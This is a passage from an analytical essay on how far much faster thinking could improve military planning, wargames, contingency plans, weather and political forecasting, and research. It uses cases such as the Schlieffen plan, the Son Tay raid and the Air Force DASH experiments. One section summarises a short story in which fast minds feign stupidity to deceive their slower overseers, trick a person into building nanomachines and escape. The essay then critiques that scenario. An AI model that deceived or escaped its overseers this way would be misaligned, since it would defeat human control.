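The typical error is again 15 days with one version, but it falls to 6.7 days with ten and 5 days with 1,000. Varying the assumptions removes two-thirds of the error, which repeating one version could not do. But this works only if the planner's range of assumptions is centred near the truth. If the planner underrates the defenders' will to fight in every version, as many analysts did in 2022, that mistake is part of the shared error, which adding versions does not reduce.

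Varied runs can also help a planner even when they can't predict what will happen. Suppose plan A succeeds in 95% of games if the defenders collapse and in 10% if they fight, while plan B succeeds in 70% and 60%, respectively. Plan B is then better whenever the chance that they will fight is above one in three. The planner still doesn't know that chance, but now knows to investigate it.

Each extra yes-or-no assumption doubles the number of combinations, so a planner who tries them all can handle only about ten more assumptions with a thousandfold speed-up. Testing a sample of the combinations is often enough to find which ones matter, though it may miss a rare dangerous one.

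Speed has a clearer benefit once a war begins, because the planner can use each report from the front to discard some versions of the model and then run the rest again. A staff that needs two weeks for a game would finish after the situation had changed. A mind with S = 1,000 could do the same work in 20 minutes. By the fourth day of the war in Ukraine, a planner could have discarded the versions in which Kyiv fell in three days, but a planner most needs the answer during those first three days.

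Replaying a wargame with different assumptions doesn't test the ones nobody thinks to vary. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design political wargames in the Cold War, observed that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. American officers wargamed a Pacific war for two decades and, by Nimitz's account, never imagined the kamikaze. A separate team playing the enemy (Red) helps because its members may think of something the home side (Blue) has missed. A single mind that plays both sides loses some of this benefit, even over a thousand games, because it misses the same ideas in both roles.

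### Language models as players

Anyone running thousands of wargames would need an opponent for each one, and language models are the obvious candidates. If the models act differently from the people they represent, that difference will bias every game. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues reported that language models and human experts behaved differently in wargames.

*WGSR-Bench* (2025) compares three groups of people with three language models on strategic reasoning in a wargame, including how well they understand an opponent. Professional players scored 85.7 and an elite group 85.5. The best model, DeepSeek R1, scored nearly 29 points below the weakest human group, people with only general ability. The models' results also varied more across tasks than people's did. Qwen3 was generally worse than R1 at explaining an opponent's behaviour but slightly better at predicting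 long-term rewards. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap.

The studies from 2026 concentrate on nuclear decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that frontier models show sophisticated reasoning in simulated nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) examines how frontier models behave in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Sophisticated reasoning makes a model harder to beat, but it does not show that a human government would make the same choices.

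A more skilled Red can even resemble the real enemy less. A top chess program finds better moves than any grandmaster, so it is a poor guide to which mistakes a grandmaster will make. A general who rehearses only against a superhuman Red may give up a simple plan that would have worked against the real enemy.

Models could also serve as umpires, which would let freely assessed games run at machine speed. They would then determine how bombing affects morale, as the Sigma umpires did, and any error in their assumptions would affect every game. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes that people who use AI models to grade work borrow the practices of wargame umpires.

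Green's experiments suggest a better test of models as players. Researchers could have models act out past disputes and count how often they reach the decision the real parties made. The disputes would have to be obscure enough that their outcomes are not in the models' training data.

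## Preparing for contingencies and rehearsing operations

A planner who doesn't know which war is coming can still prepare for several. A contingency plan is a set of instructions in the form "if this happens, do that". When one event can follow another, the instructions form a tree. For example, a convoy crosses a bridge if it is standing and otherwise heads for the ford. If the river is too high to ford, the convoy waits for the engineers. Each complete sequence of events is a branch, and a complete plan has a response for every branch.

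### Counting the branches

Each yes-or-no uncertainty doubles the number of branches in a contingency plan, so k uncertainties give 2^k branches. Ten give 1,024, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion. A thousandfold speed-up therefore lets a planner cover only about ten more uncertainties, and the same is true of the assumptions in a wargame.

Suppose each branch takes an hour of thought and the planner works round the clock for a day.

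| S | Branches planned in a day | Uncertainties fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 24,000 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 million | 24 |

An operation with 40 uncertainties has about a trillion branches, which would keep even the fastest of these minds busy for 125 calendar years.

Planners can avoid most of this work because many branches need the same response. If any of 20 lorries might break down, there are about a million combinations. But if the lorries are interchangeable, only the number of breakdowns matters, which leaves 21 cases.

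Planners can also drop unlikely branches. Suppose each of 20 things has a 5% chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that no more than three go wrong is then 98%, and only 1,351 of the million branches have three failures or fewer. Planning for those would take one person about eight months of 40-hour weeks, while a mind with S = 1,000 would finish in under an hour and a half. In war, though, an enemy will look for the branches the planner dropped, and failures often share a cause. A storm can ground the helicopters and flood the ford on the same night, so several failures at once are more likely than this calculation implies.

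Another approach is to choose a plan that works tolerably in many contingencies, even if it is not the best for any of them. A convoy with a fifth more fuel than it needs can take a detour, wait for a bridge or turn back without a separate plan for each case. But the convoy has to load the extra fuel before it leaves, and that fuel takes up space that could hold ammunition.

### Replanning instead of preparing

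Planning ahead saves thinking time when an event happens, but a very fast mind has less need to save that time. Suppose 20 uncertainties resolve one after another, and each development takes an hour of thought. Planning for every branch in advance takes about a million hours of thought, which is 44 calendar days at S = 1,000. Planning for each development only after it happens takes 20 hours of thought in total, or 3.6 calendar seconds per development. Human staff would need an hour for each development, so they have to plan ahead for any that require a faster response.

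Replanning cannot replace physical preparation. If a helicopter breaks down, a fast mind can decide within seconds to use a spare, but only if somebody brought one. Forces, supplies and access to bases must all be in place beforehand, and arranging them takes calendar time. When planning ahead, a fast planner should therefore look mainly for things that must be ready before the operation starts, and leave most other decisions until the day. Faster thinking makes it easier to work out what these preparations are worth, but does not reduce their cost. For example, if a breakdown has a 10% chance of happening and would lose 100 points, a spare helicopter that prevents the loss is worth up to 10 points.

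### The Schlieffen plan

Before 1914 the German General Staff expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Alfred von Schlieffen, its chief until the beginning of 1906, left a memorandum proposing to send most of the army through Belgium and the Netherlands and defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, dropped the invasion of the Netherlands from the plan, and the staff revised its railway timetables every year. Historians disagree about how much of the 1914 plan was Schlieffen's. Terence Zuber has argued that the memorandum was never a real war plan.

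All this work made the start fast and orderly. In August 1914 the railways took about 1.5 million soldiers to the western frontier in little more than two weeks. The staff controlled the trains and could calculate almost everything about them in advance.

The German staff had much less control over what came next. Belgium resisted and wrecked railway lines, Britain entered the war, and Russia invaded East Prussia sooner than the staff had expected. Moltke sent two corps east from the armies in France and Belgium, but they arrived too late for the main battle. The German right wing marched hundreds of kilometres and outran its supplies, while the French moved troops towards Paris by rail. In September the French and British stopped the German advance at the Marne. More planning could not have made the infantry march faster, and Schlieffen's memorandum had relied on army corps that Germany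 did not have.

The staff also lacked an up-to-date alternative, because in 1913 it had stopped updating its plan for a large eastern deployment. On 1 August the Kaiser came to believe that Britain would keep France out of the war and asked Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of such an army. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the staff's railway section, later published a book arguing that the railways could have managed it.

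Replanning at S = 1,000 would have helped here, because a year of work on timetables would have taken less than nine hours. But the trains would still have needed weeks to move the army. The Kaiser had also misunderstood the British position, so the new plan would have been based on a false report.

### McRaven on repetition and surprise

A raid is small enough for its participants to rehearse in full. William McRaven, a US Navy officer who later led Special Operations Command, wrote a 1993 thesis on why raids succeed and turned it into a 1995 book, *Spec Ops*. He compared eight operations, from the German glider assault on a Belgian fort in 1940 to the Israeli rescue of hostages at Entebbe in 1976. His central idea, as Small Wars Journal explains, is relative superiority, which a small attacking force has once it gains a lasting advantage over a larger enemy. Navy Reads (2018) quotes McRaven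 as saying that no special operation can succeed without relative superiority, though achieving it does not guarantee success.

McRaven identified six principles that help a force achieve relative superiority: simplicity, security, repetition, surprise, speed and purpose. Repetition reduces friction, because people who have practised a task many times do not have to work out what to do in the dark. Surprise gives the force a few minutes before the defenders can respond. McRaven used "speed" to mean reaching the objective quickly, which takes more than fast thinking.

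Repeated rehearsals can endanger surprise because each one takes time and gives someone another chance to notice. A fast mind could rehearse thousands of times unobserved in a simulation, but the soldiers would still have to practise. CNA (2020), an American research organisation, notes that McRaven's theory has attracted some criticism. The theory rests on eight famous raids, which is a small sample, and its claim about relative superiority is hard to test if the main sign that a force achieved it is the raid's success.

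### The Son Tay raid

McRaven, in *Spec Ops*, called the 1970 raid on Son Tay "the best modern example of a successful spec op". It rescued nobody.

In May 1970 American analysts found signs of prisoners of war at a compound in Son Tay, about 50 kilometres west of Hanoi. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay* (2018) describes the preparations for a rescue. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the idea in July, and training began in Florida in August. The raiders practised on a full-size copy of the camp made of wooden posts and cloth. The CIA also built them a tabletop model to study from any angle and under simulated phases of the moon.

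By early October the ground troops had practised all or part of the raid about 170 times. SOFREP, a military news site, reports that during a full dress rehearsal with a flight of five and a half hours, the assault helicopter was so cramped that the soldiers got leg cramps, which ruined their timing. They switched to a larger helicopter and practised landing it in the mock courtyard 31 times. A simulation would have revealed the leg cramps only if its designers had modelled how a long flight in a cramped cabin would affect the soldiers.

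On the night of the raid, one helicopter crash-landed inside the camp as planned. Another, carrying the ground commander and 22 men, landed by mistake at a compound 400 metres away with more than 100 enemy troops. The raiders had practised for the loss of part of the force, and Barnett's *The Son Tay Raid, need for special operations forces* (2015) reports that they switched to an alternate plan at once. The mission commander, Leroy Manor, wrote in his after-action report, quoted by Oettinger, that each man knew "precisely what his task was under each contingency".

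The raiders spent 29 minutes on the ground, one less than planned. One man broke an ankle and another had a minor bullet wound. The mistaken landing helped, because the commander's group attacked troops who might otherwise have surprised the raiders at the camp.

But the cells were empty, because North Vietnam had moved the prisoners in July, before any of the rehearsals. In its training plan for exercises starting in mid-August, the Joint Contingency Task Force stated that intelligence sources had confirmed that Americans were at the camp. On the morning of 20 November, hours before the launch, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency brought the chairman of the Joint Chiefs two equally large stacks of evidence, one suggesting that the prisoners were still there and the other that they had gone.

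Amidon's *Groupthink, Politics, and the Decision to Attempt the Son Tay Rescue* blames the decision on groupthink. The decision may still have been reasonable, since even a 50% chance of rescuing dozens of prisoners could justify the risk. Rehearsal made the raid more likely to succeed if the prisoners were there, but it had no effect on whether they were.

Faster planning might have let the raiders arrive just before the prisoners left in mid-July. Training took about nine and a half weeks, from mid-August to the first suitable moonlight on 21 October. If a fast mind had produced the complete plan as soon as analysts saw the photographs in May, the same training would have ended between early July and early August. The raid actually took place a month after the October date, because Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had ruled that date out for diplomatic reasons.

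### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, several companies and a team of military programmers had about two weeks to build planning software. The Air Force then compared people working without the software with people using it, or with the software's own plans. The participants included battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

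| Experiment | Task | Speed and number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, spring | Decide what actions are possible against a target | Decisions seven times faster with software, three times as many valid options | Software errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH-2, summer | Match weapons to targets | Staff: 3 plans in 16 minutes. Software: 10 in about 8 seconds | Accounts differ |
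| DASH-3, autumn | Write plans involving air, sea, space and cyber forces | Staff: about 19 minutes. Software: under a minute | Staff: 48% viable. Best software: 97% |

The DASH-1 figures come from an official Air Force account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Participants faced similar but not identical scenarios with and without the software, so practice may account for some of their improvement.

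Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software in DASH-2 wrote each plan about 400 times faster than the staff did. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might choose an infrared-guided weapon when the weather was cloudy. He blamed the short development time and expected that people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

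The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favourable and reports that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. Both descriptions could be true if the staff made as many mistakes as the software. The article also reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A single fault had evidently spoiled many of the plans, and generating more plans with the same software would have repeated it.

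Checking can also use up the time the software saves. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If an officer needed two minutes to check each solution, checking ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three plans of their own. Checking all 300 would take ten hours. A fast mind could also do the checking, but it would need the relevant knowledge, such as that infrared weapons work badly in cloud.

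Only DASH-3 gives good evidence that faster planning also produced better plans, and its conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiment, explained why in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship, and put the participants under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people often forgot or misremembered. The developers of the best program had reformatted all the data so that the program could use it. The 97% figure is for that program alone, and Ohlund said none of the programs was ready for operational use.

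DASH-3 was also a poor test of whether developers had fixed the weather problem. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation did not fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. In the same account, Ohlund gives a good reason to want many plans even though commanders will carry out only a few. A bomber may have several possible routes, each needing different refuelling and protection, and working them all out keeps those options open as the situation changes.

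A follow-up in May 2026 joined three kinds of software into one process. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes an officer who said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had previously needed for one. This is one officer's estimate, but a five- or sixfold gain for the whole job is much smaller than the 400-fold gain for writing plans in DASH-2. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* (Henley, 2026) reports that the number and quality of plans improved during the second week, after participants had told the developers what was wrong with the earlier ones.

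## Limits set by missing information and chaotic systems

A planner who thinks for long enough can work out any fact that follows from what they already know, but can learn other facts only through observation. The planners of the Son Tay raid could calculate from astronomical tables which nights would have suitable moonlight, but not whether the prisoners were still in the camp, because their files did not contain enough information to determine this.

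Probability theory gives an exact test of whether a report can help:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the prisoners are there ÷ chance of the report if they have gone).

Suppose the odds that a camp holds prisoners are even, and a photograph shows smoke from its kitchen. If smoke is three times as likely when prisoners are there, the odds rise to 3 to 1. If the guards would cook either way, the odds stay even. A fast mind could study the photograph for a subjective year and perhaps notice a detail that everyone else had missed, but once it has worked out what each detail implies, further study can't change the odds.

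### How much a fast mind could infer

Nobody knows in advance how much information a dataset contains, and people may overlook most of it. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes a bold case for this through a short story set in a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are common. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at the Earth, sending one bit per second. After a month and a half the flickering stops, and the next burst comes ten years later. Physicists infer that each burst is a picture of objects in an unfamiliar five-dimensional space, and they work out how the objects move.

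People eventually conclude that they live in a simulation run by aliens who are not very intelligent and are showing them a video at one frame per decade. They guess the aliens' psychology from how such creatures might have evolved, and pretend to be stupid. They persuade the aliens to let them onto their internet, read their physics papers and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The time from the first conversation to the escape is three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity. This is a speed-up of about 60 billion times, far beyond anything that existing hardware or detailed designs support.

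Yudkowsky argues that people use their data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Identifying the right plan among 1,024 equally likely enemy plans therefore takes at least ten yes-or-no facts on average. But 30 such facts could pick out one plan in a billion, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

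Some steps in the story have real precedents. Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces about 60 years before Einstein used it, and codebreakers have read short messages that the senders tried to hide. *Alien message contest solution* describes a LessWrong contest in which readers had two weeks to decode a message from imaginary aliens. The message was a file of numbers, and readers found the rule that produced it in two days. The organiser took this as evidence of the power of intelligence, but thought the puzzle was too easy. It used a standard number format, and the file contained every number the rule had produced instead of a few measurements from a larger system.

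A harder test, run as an art project in 2023, took longer. A European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien signal. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio data in ten days, but a father and daughter needed about a year to decode it as a picture of five amino acids. ESA's *To Mars and back* adds that the message's meaning is still open to interpretation. People designed both puzzles for other people to solve, which real aliens or enemies would not do.

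Other steps in the story are assumptions. Nobody has inferred an unknown species' psychology from a few pictures, or built working machines in an unfamiliar chemistry without testing them. Even within the story, much of the progress depends on new data. After ten years of thought, people have two main theories of the first picture, and the first 128 bits of the second picture rule one of them out. They have to make a major revision to the remaining theory when the third picture arrives. Later, humanity learns a great deal from the aliens' papers, which report the aliens' own experiments.

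A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes the claim about the apple. The first few frames reveal a lot, but once a mind has established that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The video also fits many theories, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The theory that masses attract each other requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture, while the apples in view show no visible attraction to each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with about 3 × 10^-12 newtons. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much.

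A mind may work out which experiment it needs, but it can't get the result from a video of apples. To measure the attraction between objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Astronomers needed precise records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of a solar eclipse to choose Einstein's theory over Newton's.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, and perhaps not the leading one, so titotal was attacking a stronger claim. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for a mind with enough computing power to search through every short theory, because the equations can be written very briefly. But a list that includes the right answer doesn't show which answer is right, so a commander with a thousand possible enemy plans, one of them correct, still doesn't know where to send his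 guns.

### Chaos and the length of a forecast

Knowing the laws and the present state of a system may not be enough to predict it far ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess. The useful length of a forecast is

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error),

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day.

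Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 5 degrees. The forecast stays useful until the error has grown 50-fold, which takes about 11 days. If the forecaster knew the temperature to within 0.0001 degrees, the forecast would last about 31 days. Measuring the temperature a thousand times more precisely therefore adds about 20 days, none of which could be gained by thinking about the original measurement for a thousand times as long.

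This assumes that the forecaster has already made the best use of the measurement. Combining a thermometer's reading with yesterday's readings and the laws of physics may give a better estimate, and a fast mind could do this more thoroughly. But as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) pointed out, when the observations fit two starting states equally well, the forecaster has no basis for saying which later state will follow.

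Speed also makes a forecast available sooner. If a human staff needs six hours to prepare one, a mind with S = 1,000 needs about 22 seconds, so the data behind its forecast are almost six hours newer when the forecast is ready. Any further speed-up can save at most those 22 seconds.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that in some fluids better instruments cannot extend a forecast indefinitely, even though the formula allows it. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to storms thousands of kilometres across. An error in a gust soon spoils the forecast for the cloud around it, and the error in the cloud later spoils the forecast for the storm. Errors grow faster in smaller motions, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before.

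A simple series shows why the total is finite. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from features 500 kilometres wide to features 1,000 kilometres wide, and each halving of the width multiplies this time by 0.63, a ratio from a standard theory of turbulence. The forecast for the 1,000-kilometre features then lasts as follows.

| Width of the largest features with errors | Length of the forecast |
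|---|---|
| 500 km | 5 days |
| 250 km | 8.1 days |
| 125 km | 10.1 days |
| 1 km | 13.4 days |
| 1 metre | 13.5 days |

Observing every metre of the atmosphere instead of every kilometre adds about three hours to the forecast range. The series adds up to 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days, a limit that even near-perfect data could not extend. Lorenz estimated this limit at slightly over two weeks. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) argues that by "the butterfly effect" he meant this absolute barrier, not just the ordinary growth of small errors.

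Meteorologists widely accept the conclusion but have questioned the calculation. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for an energy distribution that critics thought did not fit those equations. If energy falls off steeply enough in smaller motions, the barrier disappears. The smallest motions may also matter less in practice than the argument suggests. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found the biggest errors in the largest features. They concluded that errors in large features may often limit regional forecasts, which gives forecasters a reason to measure those features better.

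### The record of weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the best measured case of how extra computation affects predictions of a chaotic system. In 1950 the early computer ENIAC took about 24 hours to calculate a 24-hour forecast. Forecasting centres now use machines more than a trillion times faster.

Since about 1980, weather forecasts have gained roughly one day of useful lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Over the same period, the computers at the European weather centre became roughly 100 million times faster. Even if faster computing accounted for all of the gain, each thousandfold increase in speed would have added less than two days of lead time.

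Computing power accounts for only part of the improvement in weather forecasts, though *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* puts its share at half or more. To isolate the effect of better observations, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has re-run decades of old forecasts with one fixed version of its software. The re-run forecasts for the northern hemisphere improved only modestly over the years, so better models and better ways of combining observations account for most of the gain there. New observations made a larger difference in the southern hemisphere, where satellites filled huge gaps over the oceans.

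Better use of the same data can therefore help a great deal while the model is poor. Lorenz (1982) estimated how much by comparing the errors of real forecasts with the rate at which two similar runs of the European model drifted apart. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, and that further improvement would require a better forecast for the first day. A fast mind might have achieved that three-day gain sooner. But the researchers who improved the models found their errors by checking forecasts against each new day's weather, and thinking faster would not have given them those observations any earlier.

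Machine-learned models have since made it possible to produce forecasts with far less computing. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine, and it beat the European centre's main model on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. In 2025, the centre began running a machine-learned model of its own alongside the older one. These models were trained on about 40 years of past weather, and most still start from the same estimate of current weather as conventional models. They have generally extended useful forecasts by a day or less.

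### Forecasting political events

Political events have no known equations, so λ can't be measured for them, but forecasts of them also become less accurate further ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues on superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Better judgement can therefore make forecasts useful much further ahead, at least over the first year. In Philip Tetlock's earlier studies, political experts' accuracy declined towards chance at about five years.

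An AI first won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting many kinds of events, in September 2026. AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a season has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part.

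Larger comparisons suggest that the best machines and people are about level. In a tournament in early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25, with a margin of error of about 3.6, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. They had scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Combining the forecasts of a few good bots seemed to help a little, but teams of more than ten did worse as weaker bots joined.

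In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on its own test, although its human forecasts dated from 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the forecasters tested there, human or machine, had clearly beaten the market prices they were given. The prices may already have contained most of what anyone could infer from public information. But some AI developers have made money betting against such prices, so the prices probably leave some of it out.

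These AI forecasters are already fast. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company says that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast by superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one company's AI needs ten minutes and a few dollars. That is roughly a thousandfold saving in calendar time, and so far it has produced forecasts of about the same accuracy, much sooner and for many more questions.

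Nobody has properly tested AIs on the forecasts that strategy needs most. The Metaculus Cup covers only the next four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers were mostly the shortest-range ones. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also lists long-range forecasting as an unsolved problem. It lists conditional forecasting too, such as predicting whether an enemy will negotiate if a blockade begins. About a year earlier, AIs had done significantly worse on conditional questions.

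Developers can have an AI practise repeatedly on past events, giving it only the information available at the time. A fast mind could learn a great deal this way, but history contains few wars, and replaying one many times still yields only the outcome that occurred. Repetition cannot fill gaps in the record, just as it cannot correct errors in a wargame's model. The record is even less complete when opponents conceal their plans.

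### Choosing what to observe

Anders Sandberg has pointed out that a decision cannot sensibly come before the information it depends on. If a scout will return in six hours and the staff needs an hour to think about the report, they decide after seven hours. A mind with S = 1,000 decides after six hours and four seconds, and one with S = 1,000,000 decides less than four seconds sooner. Either mind could act earlier on a guess, and should if the harm from waiting would outweigh the report's likely benefit.

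The best reply is that a fast mind can use the wait to choose better observations. Suppose an enemy headquarters is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places and each observation takes an hour. Checking the places one at a time takes about 512 hours on average, or three weeks. If each observation can rule out half of the remaining places, ten hours are enough. This is the largest gain that Yudkowsky's limit allows, and it depends on finding observations that split the possibilities in half.

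Machines can already do some of this. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, describes putting AI agents in five virtual worlds with made-up laws, which they had to discover by experiment. Performance had risen sharply in six months but varied widely between models and worlds. In a separate task, an agent mixed virtual alloys from 40 ingredients, incurred a penalty for each experiment and chose when to stop. More elaborate software around the model brought almost no automatic benefit. Simulated experiments give results at machine speed, so these tests measure how well an agent chooses experiments but leave out the delays of a real laboratory.

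Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, American codebreakers had partly read Japanese messages about an attack on a place called "AF". They suspected that it was Midway, but others disagreed. The codebreakers decided to test this rather than study the same messages for longer. They had the base at Midway report by radio, without using a secure code, that its water plant had broken down. Then they waited until the Japanese reported in a message that AF was short of water.

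## Waiting for experiments, machines and people

Faster thinking would not have made the Japanese message about Midway's water arrive any sooner. Most projects involve similar waits for an experiment to finish, a machine to move or a person to answer.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and that only the thinking gets faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/S).

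This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors don't speed up the parts of a program that must run in sequence. If a project takes 100 days and 90 of them are spent thinking, a mind with S = 1,000 does the thinking in about two hours. The rest still takes ten days, so the project is finished 9.9 times as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | S = 10 | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
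|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If half of a project's time goes to waiting, even an infinitely fast mind would only double the project's speed. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode sped up whole tasks by less than it sped up the writing, which is a mild version of this effect.

### Slow sensors and slow machines

According to Anders Sandberg, a fast mind has trouble observing at its own pace because it receives little signal in each moment, and it has trouble acting at that pace because large machines respond slowly.

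Suppose a camera pixel catches 10,000 photons a second from a dim object. Chance makes the count vary by about 100, or 1%. At S = 1,000, one subjective second is a millisecond, in which the pixel catches about ten photons. That count varies by about three, or 32%, so the picture is much noisier. A bigger lens or a brighter lamp would help. The mind could also add up the light over a full second, but then it would see no faster than a person does.

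Large machines respond slowly because forces take time to travel through them and their mass takes time to speed up or slow down. A vibration travels through steel at about five kilometres a second, so a push at one end of a 300-metre ship takes 0.06 seconds to reach the other. At S = 1,000, that is a subjective minute. A loaded supertanker needs roughly a quarter of an hour to stop, or ten subjective days. Smaller machines respond faster, and the microscopic mirrors in a digital projector can tilt thousands of times a second.

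A fast mind could use these delays to control more machines. At S = 1,000, it could give each of 1,000 drones as much thought as a human pilot gives one, but the drones would not turn any faster.

Digital work has much shorter waits. A proof checker, a software test or an attack on a computer network can give a result within seconds. But a computer does not run faster because the mind using it does. If a program's tests take ten minutes, a mind with S = 1,000 waits a subjective week for them. Training a large AI model can take two months, or 164 subjective years for the same mind.

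### Rearranging the work

Amdahl's law assumes that the project keeps the same steps in the same order. People choose those steps partly to save thinking time, because an hour of an expert's attention often costs more than another run of the equipment. A fast mind thinks quickly but still has to wait for experiments, so it should do much more thinking if that saves even one experiment.

Suppose a human team needs 20 experiments, each lasting a week, and spends a week thinking before each one. The project takes 40 weeks. The table shows several ways for a mind with S = 1,000 to complete the project.

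| Way of working | Calendar time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20 experiments, one after another | 20 weeks | 2 |
| 100 subjective weeks of thought before each experiment, if this cuts the number to five | 5.5 weeks | 7.3 |
| The original 20 experiments in four batches of five | 4 weeks | 10 |
| One decisive experiment | 1 week | 40 |

Choosing experiments more carefully saves time only if thought can show that some are unnecessary. Running experiments in batches requires five sets of equipment, built beforehand, and experiments that do not depend on one another's results. If the project needs even one experiment, it will take at least a week unless someone finds a quicker experiment that answers the same question.

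### How much intelligence can speed up research

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, doubted that thought could replace much of this waiting. In *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, he used the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as cancer and ageing. He was criticizing a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some from laboratories by email, and has the parts for a molecular machine two days later.

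Kelly expected that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared. Nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading everything written about cells, and physicists would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than a cell, but researchers still have to check it against real cells, which grow at their usual pace. He accepted that AI would speed up science. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he added that the most persistent researchers sometimes succeed where the smartest fail, because they repeat an experiment until it works. A fast mind would have the persistence to do this, but each repetition would take as long as before.

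Protein folding provides some evidence for both sides. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 examples, which biologists had worked out by experiment over some 50 years. It then predicted the shapes of more than 200 million others, each of which might have taken a laboratory months or years to work out. The program needed the earlier experiments, as Kelly would expect, but it then made many new ones unnecessary. Researchers still can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether a drug aimed at it is safe.

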